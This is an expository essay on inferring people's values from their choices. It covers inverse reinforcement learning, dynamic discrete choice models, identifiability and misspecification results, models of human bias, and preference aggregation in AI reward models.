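Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this "dynamic discrete choice" model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same model for sequences too. One person receives random shocks with an average of zero, while another receives no shocks but gains a bonus for the entropy of their own choices. If the bonus matches the shocks in size, both people have the same Q for every action and choose it with the same frequency, so they can't be told apart by their behaviour, however much data is collected. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) likewise concludes that the two approaches "reduce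 to the same mathematical object".

To estimate rewards, Rust's method starts with a guess, solves for the value of every situation, compares the predicted choices with the data, and revises the guess. This takes a long time when there are many situations. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut that uses the choice shares themselves. Combining the exponential rule with the soft maximum gives

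V(s) = Q(s, a) − ln(share of a) ÷ β

for any action a. If β = 1 and someone chooses an action with a Q of 1 half the time, the whole menu is worth 1 + ln 2, or 1.69. The observer can therefore estimate the shares first and use them to work out what later situations are worth, without solving the problem again for every guess. The price is that sampling errors in the shares carry over into the rewards.

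### What the observer must fix to identify rewards

Even if we know the shares exactly, they don't determine the rewards. In a situation with three actions, the shares give two independent differences between Q-values. Ten such situations give 20 differences, but there are 30 unknown rewards, and the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also unknown.

The discount factor γ, which the observer has to supply, can by itself change the inferred ratio of two rewards. Suppose someone chooses a reward of 1 now as often as a reward of R next year. Under the exponential rule, the two options must have equal Q-values, so γ × R = 1. The same choices therefore imply that R is 1 if γ is 1, and that R is 2 if γ is ½.

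Beliefs have the same effect. If the person does not discount but thinks the later reward has only a 50% chance of arriving, R is again 2. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from what happened after each action. If people's beliefs are wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis in which the researchers instead took the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and inferred what servers believed about their chances.

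*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how beliefs can distort the rewards inferred when people compare short clips of behaviour, a common way to train AI systems. In its example, a person wants a robot on a grid to reach some treasure quickly. The person prefers a clip in which the robot moves left, away from the treasure, because they wrongly believe that the left edge of the grid connects to the right edge. An observer who assumes that the person knows the true layout will infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself.

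Their remedy is to estimate two functions from the choices, one for the rewards within a clip and another for what the person expects after it ends. They prove that this recovers a reward function that expresses the person's goals even if the person's beliefs are false. The proof assumes that people compare clips by imagining a single consistent way events will continue, and the supporting tests are computational.

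A further ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the discount factor and the beliefs. Suppose γ is 1 and option A leads to one ending with a reward of 1. Option B has no reward of its own but leads to a second menu of two endings, each with a reward of 1. If choosing B instead had a reward of −5 and each of its endings had a reward of 6, every route would have the same total as before, so the choices would be the same. The observer therefore cannot tell whether B is neutral and leads to something fairly good, or is unpleasant and leads to something excellent.

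The difference matters when conditions change. If the second menu closes, so that B leads nowhere, B is worth 0 in the first case and −5 in the second. With β = 1, the exponential rule predicts that 27% of people would still choose B in the first case, but only 0.2% in the second.

More generally, the observer can add any number to all the rewards in a situation and subtract γ times that number from the reward of any action that is certain to lead there. Kang credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving that this is the only ambiguity left once the discount factor and transition probabilities are fixed. The usual solution is to fix the reward of one *reference action* in every situation. In the example, fixing the reward of one of B's endings at 1 rules out the version with −5 and 6. Likewise, fixing ten of the 30 rewards would leave 20 to infer from the 20 differences.

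Some reference actions have a natural justification. In a study of serialised fiction readers that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers gave stopping a reward of zero, since a reader who stops pays nothing and gets no more of the story. In other cases the choice is arbitrary. Kang calls the reference action a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because assigning the wrong value to the reference action gives wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions, even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly.

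*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out that an arbitrary reference reward is enough to find some reward function compatible with the observed behaviour. But an observer who wants to know what an ending is worth to someone needs the correct reference reward. The reference action's reward plays the same role as the zero of utility in a single choice, except that a sequence of choices needs a separate zero for every situation. Ratios between inferred rewards are meaningless if the observer set those zeros for convenience.

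More varied data can replace some of these assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the rewards up to a constant. In the example, closing the second menu and counting how many people still choose B would distinguish a reward of 0 from one of −5. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), some quantities do not require a reference action, because they are the same under every reward function that fits the choices. Predictions for new conditions can also succeed. Rawat and Rust describe a model by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin that accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change in a field experiment, using only data from the control group.

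### The value of a later menu

What the noise represents makes no difference to a single choice, but it affects what people do when one choice leads to another. Take options A and B again, with a reward of 1 for every ending, no reward for choosing B itself, and β = γ = 1. How often someone chooses B depends on how they value the menu it leads to.

Someone who uses the soft maximum values the menu at ln(e + e) = 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. The odds in favour of B are then exp(1.69 − 1) = 2, so they take B two thirds of the time. Someone who uses only the best ending values the menu at 1 and takes B half the time. Both follow the exponential rule at every menu, and both split evenly between the two endings after taking B.

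A third possibility is that people expect to make mistakes at the second menu and value it by the average of what they will end up with. This gives the same result as the best ending when the endings are equal, but not when one of them is worth 0:

| How the person values the second menu | Share of B if its endings are worth 1 and 1 | Share of B if its endings are worth 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft maximum | 67% | 58% |
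| Best ending | 50% | 50% |
| Average of their own later choices | 50% | 43% |

If B offers a good ending, adding a poor one makes B more attractive under the soft maximum but less attractive to someone who fears choosing the poor ending by accident.

Suppose an observer sees people choose B two thirds of the time and split evenly between its two endings, and sets the value of A's ending at 1. If the observer assumes the exponential rule with the soft maximum, each of B's endings is also worth 1. If the observer assumes the exponential rule and that people look only at the best ending, each of B's endings is worth 1.69, which is ln 2 more than A's. Under the proportional rule, B itself is worth 2.

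A larger β doesn't remove the difference. Under the soft maximum, the second menu's advantage is (ln 2)/β, and multiplying it by β always gives odds of 2:1. The difference also grows with the number of later choices. Suppose γ is 0.9, all rewards are equal, and one road never forks while another leads to an endless series of two-way forks. Someone who uses the soft maximum will choose the road with the forks 512 times as often as the other, while someone who looks only at the best continuation will choose each road half the time.

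Inverse reinforcement learning commonly uses two versions of the exponential choice rule. One applies the rule to the value of the best continuation, and the other, maximum causal entropy, uses the soft maximum. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists both among the field's three standard models, along with perfectly optimal behaviour. It uses "Boltzmann-rational" only for the first version, but other researchers also use "Boltzmann" for the second, so readers can't tell from the name alone which equation was used.

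Rawat and Rust consider it inconsistent with the shocks in Rust's model to look only at the best continuation, since a person who will receive helpful shocks later should take them into account now. They also note that doing so favours paths with fewer branches. In the example, all three endings have the same total reward, but people who look only at the best continuation reach A's ending half the time and each of B's endings a quarter of the time. Under the soft maximum, they reach each ending a third of the time, as if they had applied the exponential rule once to a list of complete paths.

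The soft maximum is not correct for every chooser. If the noise reflects real changes in what suits people, such as wanting one ending on rainy days and the other on dry ones, a menu with both is worth more than either alone. But if the noise consists of mistakes, adding an equally good second ending does not make the menu more valuable. The soft maximum also counts near-identical endings as separate opportunities, which brings back the duplicates problem.

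Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, asks whether the extra value can be consistent with expected utility theory. A lottery that gives each of B's endings half the time is worth 1, but a menu from which someone picks each ending half the time is worth 1.69 under the soft maximum. Pitis resolves the conflict by applying expected utility to chance events in the environment but not to the person's own choices. The extra 0.69 is then an "option premium", the value of being able to choose the outcome instead of having it imposed.

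Pitis proves that, with at least three actions, a few conditions imply both the exponential rule and the soft maximum. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an action must never make a menu worse. The odds between two actions may depend only on the difference between their values. The most demanding condition is that an action's probability may depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it. Removing one ending from B's menu lowers the menu's value from 1.69 to 1, and the formula in the proof gives that ending the correct probability, 1 − exp(−0.69) = ½.

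Pitis offers these conditions as a guide to designing artificial agents, not as a description of people. Pitis describes the choice between the soft maximum and the best continuation as a decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose. The proof also relies on the premise that this ability has value. Bernheim and colleagues' games with imposed divisions of money suggest that this premise can fail for people.

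Skalse and Abate suggest another reason why the soft version might describe people. Someone with limited attention may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, because missing a connection would wipe out the time saved. The entropy bonus roughly captures this caution by favouring situations in which many actions turn out well. But averaging over a person's own later choices also accounts for the risk of mistakes, and it adds no bonus for having two equally good endings.

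An observer can test which model applies by removing one of B's endings. If people use the soft maximum and all endings are worth 1, B's share should fall from two thirds to a half. If they look only at the best ending, and each of B's endings is worth 1.69, the share should stay at two thirds. Asking people to score the endings would provide separate evidence, since only the soft maximum implies that all endings have equal value.

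### Inferred rewards and self-reported impulsivity

Few studies compare rewards inferred in this way with what people report about themselves. Lee, Song and colleagues (2024) did so with a driving game in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*. They asked 47 students in Seoul to drive a simulated car along a motorway as fast as possible without hitting other cars. The students earned points faster at higher speeds and lost 200 points if they crashed. They also completed the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about how impulsively they behave in general.

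In one study, researchers inferred a separate reward function for each driver using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains one neural network to distinguish the person's driving from an artificial driver's, while training the artificial driver to imitate the person. The resulting artificial drivers predicted 64% of people's actions on average, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible actions.

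Two simple measures of driving, average speed and number of crashes, correlated only weakly with impulsivity (0.08 and 0.15), though more impulsive drivers did earn lower scores in the game (−0.46). The inferred rewards were higher for more impulsive drivers in specific situations, namely at top speed close behind another car (correlations of 0.35 to 0.39) and between 1.8 and 1.2 seconds before an overtaking manoeuvre that involved changing lanes (0.46). Lee and colleagues predicted the questionnaire scores from three measures based on the inferred rewards, and these predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.72, compared with 0.48 for predictions from driving performance.

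The figure of 0.72 is probably too high because Lee and colleagues included only reward measures that already correlated with the questionnaire among the same 47 people. One of the three measures came from a grid of 121 combinations of speed and distance, of which four met this requirement. With so many candidates and so few drivers, some correlations would appear by chance. A new group of drivers would give a fairer test. Another measure was the reward for braking at the moment of a crash, although braking was the one action that the artificial drivers did not predict much better than guessing.

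It is also unclear whether the method separated rewards from expectations. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn this split instead of fixing a reference action. Kang explains that it is guaranteed to succeed only if rewards depend on the situation and not on the action, each action in a given situation always has the same result, the situations are suitably connected, and training reaches its exact solution. A reward for braking depends on the action, so it violates the first condition. The high values before overtaking might therefore mean that impulsive drivers enjoy those moments, or that they expect to enjoy what comes next.

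The questionnaire can't resolve this because it covers general habits, not how good each moment of the drive was. The study is therefore evidence that inferred rewards can contain information about a person that average speed and crash counts miss, but it doesn't test whether the sizes of those rewards match people's own scores. Lee and colleagues leave open whether drivers experience the inferred rewards, and propose comparing these rewards with brain activity. A more direct test would be to replay each drive and ask the driver to score individual moments for how they felt and for what the driver expected to happen next.

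## How a wrong choice rule distorts the values inferred

Every method described so far assumes a rule connecting what people value to what they choose, but an observer cannot tell from the choices which rule produced them. If the assumed rule is wrong, the inferred values may be slightly off or completely reversed.

### One pattern of behaviour, many possible values

With β = 1, the exponential rule fits the commuters' choices (60% bridge, 30% tunnel and 10% ferry) if the utilities are 1.79, 1.10 and 0. It fits equally well with β = −1 and utilities of −1.79, −1.10 and 0, because β × U is the same in both cases. In the second case, the commuters like the ferry best and the bridge least, but they tend to choose the options they like less.

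*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows how general this problem is. It models a person as a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. The observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, for example one that produces it whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

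Watching the person in new environments can resolve some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

An AI system acting for the person also can't guarantee low regret, which is the reward the person loses because the system did not take the best course of action. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. The observer can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

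When several explanations fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together, and argue that it does not help here:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
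2. Given the behaviour, a few more lines of code are enough to write down three strange explanations. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Or they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. Or they are perfectly anti-rational and want to do anything else.
3. These three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
4. A sensible explanation needs more detail. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's biases would have to specify the size of each such effect.
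5. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation gives the person the opposite values, and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Mindermann and Armstrong support it partly by pointing out that people have long tried and failed to find a simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes. They prove the other steps for any programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could rig a language so that the sensible explanation had the shortest program, but they would need to know that explanation first.

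The blog post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates the argument with a machine that presses one button until an outsider intervenes, then presses another. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button and the intervention is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second and the intervention frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or perhaps the intervention changes what it enjoys. Even someone who knew the machine's entire program could not tell from it alone which interpretation is correct.

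One reader objected that a retractable pen also has a button that changes what it does, yet nobody asks what the pen wants. This is a fair criticism of the example, since such a simple machine may have no values to infer. The objection is weaker when applied to people, who do have values but are also swayed by influences that may have nothing to do with those values.

### How people infer each other's preferences

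The conclusion seems to conflict with everyday experience. Anyone who sees a stranger running after a departing bus infers that the stranger wanted to catch it, not that the stranger wanted to miss it and planned badly, and the stranger would agree.

Mindermann and Armstrong accept that people make such judgements and often agree on them. They argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must rely on shared assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. These *normative assumptions*, as the paper calls them, are about which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational.

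Even weak assumptions about how people choose can rule out many possible values. If people do better than chance at getting what they want, the commuters can't be systematically choosing what they like least. A reader of the blog post suggested assuming that people learn from experience. Suppose a toddler is repeatedly offered a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the toddler eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time, the toddler reliably picks the cupcake. If people learn from experience, this change is evidence that the toddler prefers the cupcake.

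In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) studied which assumptions people use when they infer preferences from choices. Participants saw 47 choices that someone else had made between groups of items, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item, X. If the items are sweets, for example, choosing X over A and B together is stronger evidence than choosing X over A alone. But if the items are electric shocks, accepting one shock to avoid two is weak evidence of how the person feels about that particular shock.

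The researchers compared these rankings with those of a model that inverts a choice rule. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the chooser adds up the utilities of the items in each group and follows the exponential rule. The model uses Bayes' theorem to infer the utilities that would best explain the choice. Its rankings correlated with people's at 0.98 for sweets and at 0.90 to 0.93 for shocks, depending on the definition of a preference for X. Children seem to reason similarly. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) found that when children learn about others' preferences from statistical information, their inferences match a simple economic model of choice.

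This supports the claim that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Participants treated other people's choices as almost rational, although people often choose less rationally than that. The assumptions are also not universal. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If observers share a mistaken assumption, their agreement will make a wrong inference look well supported.

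### Which errors in the rule matter

An observer may assume a plausible choice rule and still get some details wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate examine how much such errors matter when behaviour involves several steps.

Their standard is based on *policies*, which specify what to do in every situation. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The 2024 paper also measures how far apart two reward functions are, from 0 if their rankings are identical to 1 if their rankings are exactly reversed. Suppose people follow one choice rule and the observer assumes another. The inference is *robust* to this mismatch if every reward function the observer could infer is within a chosen distance of the true one.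 The definition also requires that the inference would work without the mismatch, and that the observer never sees behaviour that the assumed rule makes impossible.

The assumption of perfect rationality fails this test in almost every environment if the chosen distance is small, even when people are perfectly rational. Their behaviour shows which policies are best, but not how they would rank the others. The exponential rule does better because choice frequencies also carry information about the inferior options.

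Under the exponential rule, assuming any wrong value of β also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it changes only the unit of the inferred reward. The same holds for the weight on entropy in maximum causal entropy.

This reassuring result requires β to be the same for every choice. Suppose a commuter's utilities for bridge, tunnel and ferry are 3, 2 and 0. Bridge and tunnel are easy to compare, so β is 2 for that pair and the commuter picks the bridge 88% of the time. Tunnel and ferry are hard to compare, so β is 0.5 and the commuter picks the tunnel 73% of the time. An observer who assumes that β is always 1 will infer utilities of 3, 1 and 0. They will then recommend a coin toss between bridge and ferry over the tunnel, because the inferred expected utility of the toss is 1.5 and that of the tunnel is 1. The commuter would prefer the tunnel, because its true utility is 2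 and the toss's is still 1.5. In the strategic games of Zhu and colleagues, β seemed to fall as complexity rose, which suggests that such variation is common.

Errors in other parts of the rule can be much more harmful. Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models are not robust to any error in the discount factor, however small, at any distance below 0.5. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.90 is indifferent to an investment that requires giving up 90,000 units of reward now and returns 100,000 next year. An observer who knows the size of the return but assumes a discount factor of 0.91 will infer that the sacrifice is 91,000 units. If an adviser combines this figure with the correct discount factor, the investment will appear to lose 1,000 units. When the person's other choices involve only a few units, this error outweighs all of them.

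The same theorem holds for errors about the outcomes of actions. A bet that wins or loses a million units on a fair coin has an expected value of zero. If the observer believes the chance of winning is 50.1%, the bet appears to be worth 2,000 units. In both cases, a small error affects two large rewards that should cancel out.

A third theorem concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, whether they come from the choice rule or from a limited sample. Under any choice rule that makes behaviour change smoothly with rewards, two reward functions can rank policies in almost opposite ways and still produce nearly identical behaviour. For example, a commuter who takes the bridge instead of the tunnel 50.1% of the time ranks the two routes in the opposite order from one who takes it 49.9% of the time, but telling the two commuters apart would take a huge number of observations.

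In that example the mistake does little harm, because both commuters are nearly indifferent. The distance measure doesn't reflect this, since it compares rankings, not how much is at stake. But the theorem holds even if the observer knows the overall size of the rewards, because most of that size may come from rewards that cancel out along every route and so don't affect behaviour.

These worst-case results show that no guarantee holds across all possible reward functions. They don't show that a typical inference will fail. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the worst cases, as long as the true one isn't ruled out too. They also cite experiments by Chan and others, in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards and more accurate models reduced those errors.

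### Modelling biases and false beliefs

One way to make the rule more accurate is to include people's known biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's appeal falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. Their model divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures the strength of discounting. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only 110 ÷ 2 = $55 to them now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because 110 ÷ 32 is more than 100 ÷ 31. They will therefore plan to wait for the $110, then change their mind on day 30 and take the $100.

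The main example is a person looking for lunch in a town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A "naive" person takes the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to temptation. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The detour suggests that the person wants to eat at the café and doubts their own resolve, since it would make little sense otherwise.

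The method calculates how probable many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting, foresight and noise are, given the observed routes. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two of three occasions and took the detour to the café on the third. The proportional rule would value the doughnut shop at twice as much as the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting also infers a preference for doughnuts, and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

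To see whether this is reasonable, the researchers showed the same three routes to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. It still counts against the idea that people simply assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one.

In two further experiments, participants explained why a person had taken a particular route. When 120 participants knew that the person had accurate information and had favoured the café before, they rated temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. Participants without this background more often mentioned a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a closer doughnut shop was open. The model also ranked those two explanations above temptation.

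Human judges are a weak standard because they may share the same wrong assumptions, and Evans and colleagues call for alternatives. The person in the example was also imaginary, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. The model also rests on a normative assumption, that utilities without discounting are the person's real preferences. Someone could instead argue that a person who keeps choosing doughnuts wants them, and that the detour reflects guilt. The routes alone do not show which interpretation is right.

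Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the broader concern that a list of known biases may leave out important ones. An observer could instead try to learn the biases from data, but this brings back the problem of separating planners from rewards. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and others tried to learn the two in separate steps and met significant practical difficulties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of *resource rationality*, in which people make good use of limited time and attention. Such models restrict which mistakes are plausible without requiring a complete list of them.

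### Reward models and people who disagree

To train a reward model on human comparisons, developers of language models rely on a choice rule, usually the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the exponential rule for two options.

Developers usually fit one reward function to everyone's pooled comparisons. When people disagree, the exponential rule is misspecified for this pooled data, because the group's choices generally do not follow the rule even if each person's choices follow it exactly.

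Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much harm this can do. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means that users may get only half of what was possible. Utilities run from 0 to 1.

Some distortion is unavoidable if each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5, so that someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. One fifth of users value answer A at 1 and all other answers at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Against any other answer, A wins

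0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378 = 50%

of comparisons. Every comparison between answers is therefore an even split, and the data give no hint that A is special. Yet A has an average utility of 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others. A developer who picks among many answers at random will probably miss A and lose 60% of the possible utility.

This happens because the exponential rule is curved, so the strong feelings of A's supporters hardly show in how often people choose each option. If choice probabilities were proportional to utility, this problem would disappear. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011), cited by Gölz and colleagues, observed that if each person's utilities add up to the same total, and each person votes for one option with a probability proportional to its utility, then an option's expected number of votes is proportional to its total utility across all voters.

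The earlier example of 67 people who slightly prefer A and 33 who strongly prefer B meets the first condition, because each person's utilities add up to 11. If all of them followed the proportional rule, A would get 39.5% of the choices and B 60.5%, in proportion to their average utilities of 4.35 and 6.65. The proportional rule would therefore be convenient for combining people's choices, but this isn't evidence that people follow it.

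For the exponential rule, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many possible answers and each user makes one comparison. This is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.53 for β = 5. It rises with β because people who make fewer mistakes reveal less about how strongly they feel. A method called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit. Instead of fitting rewards, it looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in direct comparisons.

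The standard method can do much worse, partly because developers keep the trained model close to the original one. Suppose again that β is 5 and there are three answers. Most users (97%) value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 3% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. On average, A is worth 0.194 and B only 0.03. But against C, B wins 3.6% of comparisons and A wins 3.2%, because B's few supporters nearly always choose it over C. If most comparisons involve C, the fitted reward will be higher for B than for A. If the original model almost never produces C and the trained model must stay close to the original, training will favour B over A and lose most of the available utility. Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion in cases like this can grow exponentially with β.

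The problem remains even without a separate reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, does not maximise average reward when users' preferences differ. The paper proposes a correction that requires a second comparison from each user.

Another remedy is to give different answers to different people. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, adapt Nash learning to use any information a system has about its users, such as their age or expertise. They guarantee the same limit on distortion for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. When members of a group share a favourite answer that the system is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1.

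The researchers tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison from each person's ratings, trained the methods on some people's comparisons and measured utility with other people's ratings. For the group that each method served worst, distortion averaged 1.08 for the new method and 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which trains on the whole population, left some group worse off than random serving did.

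The test is limited because it included no standard reward model and the researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data. The comparisons also came from the ratings, so the experiment could not show what happens when people's choices and scores conflict. The guarantees in both papers assume that everyone follows the exponential rule with the same β. Temptation, false beliefs and other departures from that rule could cause further losses.

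### How language models predict human choices

A language model that assists someone also has to predict and interpret their choices, even if nobody has programmed an explicit rule for doing so. Liu and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two versions of Llama 3 predict people's choices, using 9,831 choices between gambles for which they had human data. When the models reasoned step by step, they mostly predicted that people would take the gamble with the higher expected value. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule and 0.61 with people's actual choices, which had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule.

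These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because each prediction was all or nothing while the human data were shares. Shares can't correlate perfectly with an all-or-nothing rule, even if people make only small random errors. But the pattern was similar when the researchers asked the models to predict the share of people who would choose each gamble. When they asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

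Liu and colleagues also gave the models the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's rankings for sweets correlated with people's at 0.97. The models therefore resembled people judging others' choices more than people making their own. This could make the models' mistakes hard to notice, because a user who checks a model's interpretation of someone else's choice will probably find it sensible.

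The researchers ran the experiments with the 47 choices in April and May 2024. All the models they tested are now more than two years old, so the results may not apply to current systems.

### Whether preferences should guide AI at all

Better choice rules would not satisfy critics who think preferences are the wrong target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a single utility function cannot represent everything people value, because some values have no common measure. Suppose someone is torn between a job abroad and staying near elderly parents, and would choose each half the time. Under both the proportional and the exponential rule, the options have equal utility, so a slightly higher salary should make the person choose the job more than half the time. If the person remains just as torn after a raise, the even split did not mean the options were equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest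 representing such preferences with several numbers or with ranges instead of one number.

They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as kindness or fairness, and may construct them differently in another context. An observer who infers only the preferences will not know how they would change if the reasons did. Preferences can also be objectionable, and expected utility theory provides no test for which ones are acceptable.

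Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align an AI system with standards for its social role, such as what makes a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. This avoids having to find one utility function for each person or for humanity. Inference is still needed, because a good assistant has to work out what its user wants, and negotiators have to learn what others would accept.

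A defender of inferring values could also reply that people's wants are connected. A person who carries an umbrella, waits under a shop awning and takes a taxi in the rain probably makes all three choices to stay dry. If much of what people want derives from a smaller number of such aims, evidence about some choices will help to interpret others, and the observer need not consider every possible reward function. Assuming that wants are connected in this way makes sensible explanations more plausible than Mindermann and Armstrong's strange ones, but it is the kind of assumption about people that they say an observer must add.

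The disagreement is smaller for everyday tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can be suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Recommending a river crossing may be such a task, since commuters regularly decide whether saving time is worth a toll, but advising a commuter on whether to move away from their parents probably isn't.
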